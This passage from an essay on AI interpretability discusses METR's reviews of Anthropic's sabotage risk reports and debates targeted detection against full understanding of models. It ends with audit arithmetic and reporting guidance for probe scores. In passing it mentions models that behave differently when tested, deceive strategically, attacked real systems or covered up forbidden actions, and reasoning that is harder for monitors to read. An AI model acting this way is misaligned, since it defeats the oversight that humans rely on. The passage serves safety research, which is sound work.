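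Outside reviewers can check such an argument only as far as their access allows. In March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report and other materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved it in places.

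METR's October review of the August report was much more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the review questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

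The review therefore tests Anthropic's reasoning but can't confirm the internal measurements it uses. To confirm them, METR would have needed the probe scores, the test data and preferably the model itself. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has announced an arrangement that gives independent evaluators more access.

### Which claims should researchers aim for?

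Interpretability researchers disagree about how to divide their effort between solving known problems and understanding whole models. Nanda and colleagues make the best-developed case for focusing on known problems. Their team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete reverse-engineering. It now starts from a concrete goal, such as stopping a model from acting differently in tests, and measures progress on a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that stands in for the goal. One such task is suppressing a behaviour that is known to depend on the model recognising a test.

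Their main argument comes from their own work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 improving the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity, and they now think they learned little from it, because nobody knew how a given reconstruction error affected what an SAE could do. They learned much more from tasks, such as testing whether SAE-based probes generalised better than ordinary ones. With Sonnet 4.5, a steering vector worked better than SAEs, although the field had invested far more in SAEs and the researchers understood very little of what was happening in the model.

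The argument also depends on how soon very capable AI might arrive. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value results within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives that soon. Someone who is confident that it is several decades away has less reason to agree with them.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that it now prioritizes research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than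 that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real systems or covered up forbidden actions, where it matters what the model was representing when it acted.

These are good reasons to work on presence and detection claims now. But a method can do well on a proxy task, as on any test set, without serving the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. They recommend that researchers regularly check their own tests for such gaps.

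Other critics think the approach selects the wrong research. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, interpretability methods require more resources than methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs, yet researchers judge both on the same tasks. Methods will then survive if they improve the metric, whether or not they produce understanding. The essay's example is NLAs, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that an overseer wants to monitor.

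One commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post objects that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements. Both can be true, and a field with hundreds of researchers can pursue both kinds of work, so the practical question is which kind the next researcher should do.

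The strongest argument for full understanding concerns claims that a model is free of problems. Researchers cannot design a proxy task for a problem they have not imagined, and good detectors for known problems leave the rest of the model unexamined. If researchers had an account of everything a model does, they could search it for any problem, including one they thought of only later. They could also see why the model behaves well in tests, which would help them predict whether it will keep doing so in new situations.

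Supporters of this goal include the Alignment Research Center, researchers at Goodfire, and Leo Gao, who led the work on the GPT-4 SAE and argued for the goal in a 2025 essay. After his study of neurons, Cammarata thinks the outlook may be far better than he had feared. According to Mowshowitz, some OpenAI staff welcomed Cammarata's essay as a historic moment. Interpretability researchers, including Gao, were far less excited, so people can evidently share the goal without thinking it is close.

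With the Alignment Research Center's surprise accounting, a machine could in principle search for explanations of a model and use them to estimate how often the model will do something harmful, without a person having to read every part. Once researchers agree on how to assign the probabilities, such an estimate could support an absence claim even if no human understood it.

Nanda and colleagues list obstacles to full understanding. Features may be spread over several layers. SAE reconstructions leave a large error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable a component, other components compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Models now work through long chains of reasoning and tool calls, so a complete account of one step would still leave much to explain. Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that more time and money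 would overcome these obstacles, and they consider ambitious work one reasonable bet among several, though they would judge it by its results on tasks rather than by reconstruction error.

Another view is that neither strategy will give high assurance. In 2025, Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying he didn't expect researchers to understand enough to offer "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". He supports targeted interpretability but doesn't claim that it can prove a model safe.

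Other sceptics are less hopeful about the field as a whole. One commenter on the DeepMind post, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety, thinks the disappointing results were entirely foreseeable and links to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott. The results on description length support part of this view. If the shortest accurate description of a model is nearly as long as the model itself, nobody will be able to read it, however good the tools become.

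The audit calculation shows that high assurance is far off. An audit that finds nothing reduces a 10% probability of a hidden objective to 0.1% only if it had about a 99% chance of exposing such an objective, whatever its kind. The chance was 12% in the NLA benchmark, for one planted flaw. Better tools may raise that number quickly, but to gain the last few percentage points, researchers would have to find the objectives that are hardest to detect, and they would need test cases to prove that they can.

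How much this matters depends on what happens if a problem goes undetected. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, and safeguards such as isolation and human review would fail to prevent a catastrophe in 40% of such cases. The risk of catastrophe from this source is then 0.8%. Halving either number halves the risk, so an overseer who can't strengthen the claim that such misalignment is absent can still improve the safeguards. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be, which suggests that both the claim and the safeguards need work.

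### What a report should state

Anyone who publishes a probe score or a coverage figure for use in oversight should state enough for a reader to tell which claim it supports:

- The places tested, meaning the layers, subsystems, datasets and kinds of task, and the important ones left out.
- How the researchers selected those places, how many alternatives they tried, and whether they saw test results before choosing.
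- The worst result as well as the average, with the number of examples behind each.
- The input distribution, including how it differs from real traffic and, for a monitor, how rare the problem is likely to be in use.
- The tolerance or, for a probe, the alarm threshold and its measured false-alarm rate per step, conversation or task.
- The size of the library, without dead entries, and any parts of the model that kept running unexplained during the test.
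- The unexplained share, with a description of the inputs that fall into it.

A description of the unexplained share of the ten-subsystem model would show that nearly 80 of the 91 percentage points come from the eight subsystems the makers had studied least.
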